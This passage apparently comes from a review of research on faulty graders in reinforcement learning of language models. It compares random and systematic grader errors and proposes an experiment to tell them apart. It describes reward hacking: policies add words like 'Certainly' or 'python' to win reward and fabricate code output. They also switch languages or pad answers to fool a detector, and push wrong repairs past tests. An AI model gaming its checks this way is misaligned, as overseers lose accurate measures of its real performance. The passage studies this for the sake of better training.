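These figures somewhat overstate how well Gemma 4 26B performs, because Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. They also did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so some of the differences between graders may be due to chance. They did not train any model with the expensive references, so "good enough" means close to the best of the graders they tried. Because the references were used both to measure agreement and to give the final scores, a preference that a cheap grader shares with them would count as quality. The experiment did not test whether a policy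 could learn to exploit a cheap grader's biases.

There was a lower limit on how accurate a grader could be and still be useful for training. The weakest of these graders, LFM2 24B, had an F1 of 0.54. The 8-billion-parameter model still improved slightly on the hard medical questions when trained with it, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended well below where it had started.

### Random and systematic errors

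A grader makes a random error when the mistake has nothing to do with the content of the attempt, apart from whether it was correct. If it accepts wrong attempts at a rate a and rejects correct ones at a rate b, correct attempts earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

When a and b are both 0.2, correct attempts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so J is 0.6. The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. At J = 0, correct and wrong attempts earn the same on average, so the policy has nothing to learn from, and below 0, wrong attempts earn more than correct ones.

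Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders and find that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of these studies, Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and their model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. With correct rewards, it reached 76 per cent. One exception was another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 per cent of the questions, although J is 0.4 at that error rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

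A systematic error depends on something in the attempt, such as its wording or format, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums with three to six decimal numbers, where an exact grader is easy to write, and added one fault at a time to the grader.

| Fault in the grader | What happened to true accuracy |
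|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects all answers in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stopped rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapsed to almost zero |

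Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with the exact grader, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6 per cent with the "python" fault. Both words earn full reward, so by the rule from the drawer task, attempts that contain them should become more common. But the words come with different behaviour. A model that opens with "Certainly" still does the sum as usual, while one that mentions Python writes code it cannot run and then makes up the output.

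Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage, under the exact grader, of the attempts that contain the word. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the word appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 0.33. If it appears in one correct attempt and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33. In tests with many three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value tended to stop progress early. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared before they did any damage.

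The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict how well the models performed afterwards. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained on it ended up worse. It probably pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

Rejecting correct answers did less damage because a model can change how it answers until the grader accepts the result. When the grader rejected answers in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other added repeated words that confused the language detector. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) reports a naturally occurring case, in which an exact-match grader rejected 64 per cent of one model's correct answers in Japanese and 12 per cent in English. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers,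 the model had put the number in angle brackets. In the paper's experiment, training with a rule-based grader still raised true accuracy from 64.7 to 73.5 per cent.

Occasionally using an exact grader can limit the harm from wrongly accepted answers. When progress had stopped early, using the exact grader on every tenth training step mostly restored it. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, which may cost too much if the exact grader is a person.

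### How far the results fit together

The type of error explains most of the apparent conflict. The versions of RoboReward's model probably shared the same weaknesses, so the one with fewer errors trained better policies. The Python tests that accepted wrong programs made systematic errors, but the accepted programs differed from task to task and had no common feature for a policy to exploit. Robometer gave high scores to any attempt that opened a drawer. This error was easy for the policy to find because, before training, it already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven.

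The effect of model size is harder to judge because a larger model can be either more or less vulnerable to an inaccurate reward. The weakest rubric grader harmed the smallest model most. But a more capable model is more likely to find a way to exploit the reward, and in Rajan's audit a stronger model got wrong repairs past the tests more easily. The experiment with leaky tests used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it is poor evidence that leaky tests are safe for the far larger models that AI laboratories train.

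Longer training gives a policy more time to find a weakness in its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic grader whose scores began to drift from true accuracy after about 250 steps, and a mathematics grader whose scores did so near step 450. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A 400-step experiment could therefore miss some failures. The 800-step runs with leaky tests are less likely to have missed failures on short Python programs, although they reused the same 250 training tasks.

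The closest thing to an accuracy threshold in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from VerifyBench, a benchmark for graders. Training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, and training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. That threshold is specific to those judges and tasks. The graders for "Certainly" and "python" could have started with the same accuracy, depending on how often the model used each word, and would still have led to very different policies.

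There is the least evidence about large models and long tasks, which is where investment is going. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family, and few use a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trains agents on long tasks, such as repairing software, and measures how the grader's errors affect them.

### An experiment that could decide

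A direct test would hold the error rate fixed and vary only the type of error. Researchers would choose tasks with an exact grader, train on three faulty copies of it, and keep the original for the final scores. At the start of training, each copy would accept 10 per cent of wrong attempts. The first would choose them at random every time, the second would accept a fixed and varied set of wrong answers for each task, and the third would accept any attempt with a particular feature that the model already produces occasionally.

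Training a small and a large model from each of two families on the exact grader and the three faulty ones, with five seeds per combination, takes 80 runs. Each run should last several thousand steps, with regular tests of true accuracy and of how often the feature appears. If the three faulty graders produce equally good models, a team can rely on the error rate. If only the feature does serious damage, and the damage is greater in larger models or later in training, a team should not rely on the error rate alone, and an audit should look for features that a policy could learn to exploit.

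Robotics still lacks an experiment that compares perhaps a dozen reward models from different developers on the same tasks. Before training a policy on each model, researchers would record the model's average error, its ranking score and its result on Luo and colleagues' check. After training, they would count successes and wrong-object failures separately to see which of the three measurements had predicted each.
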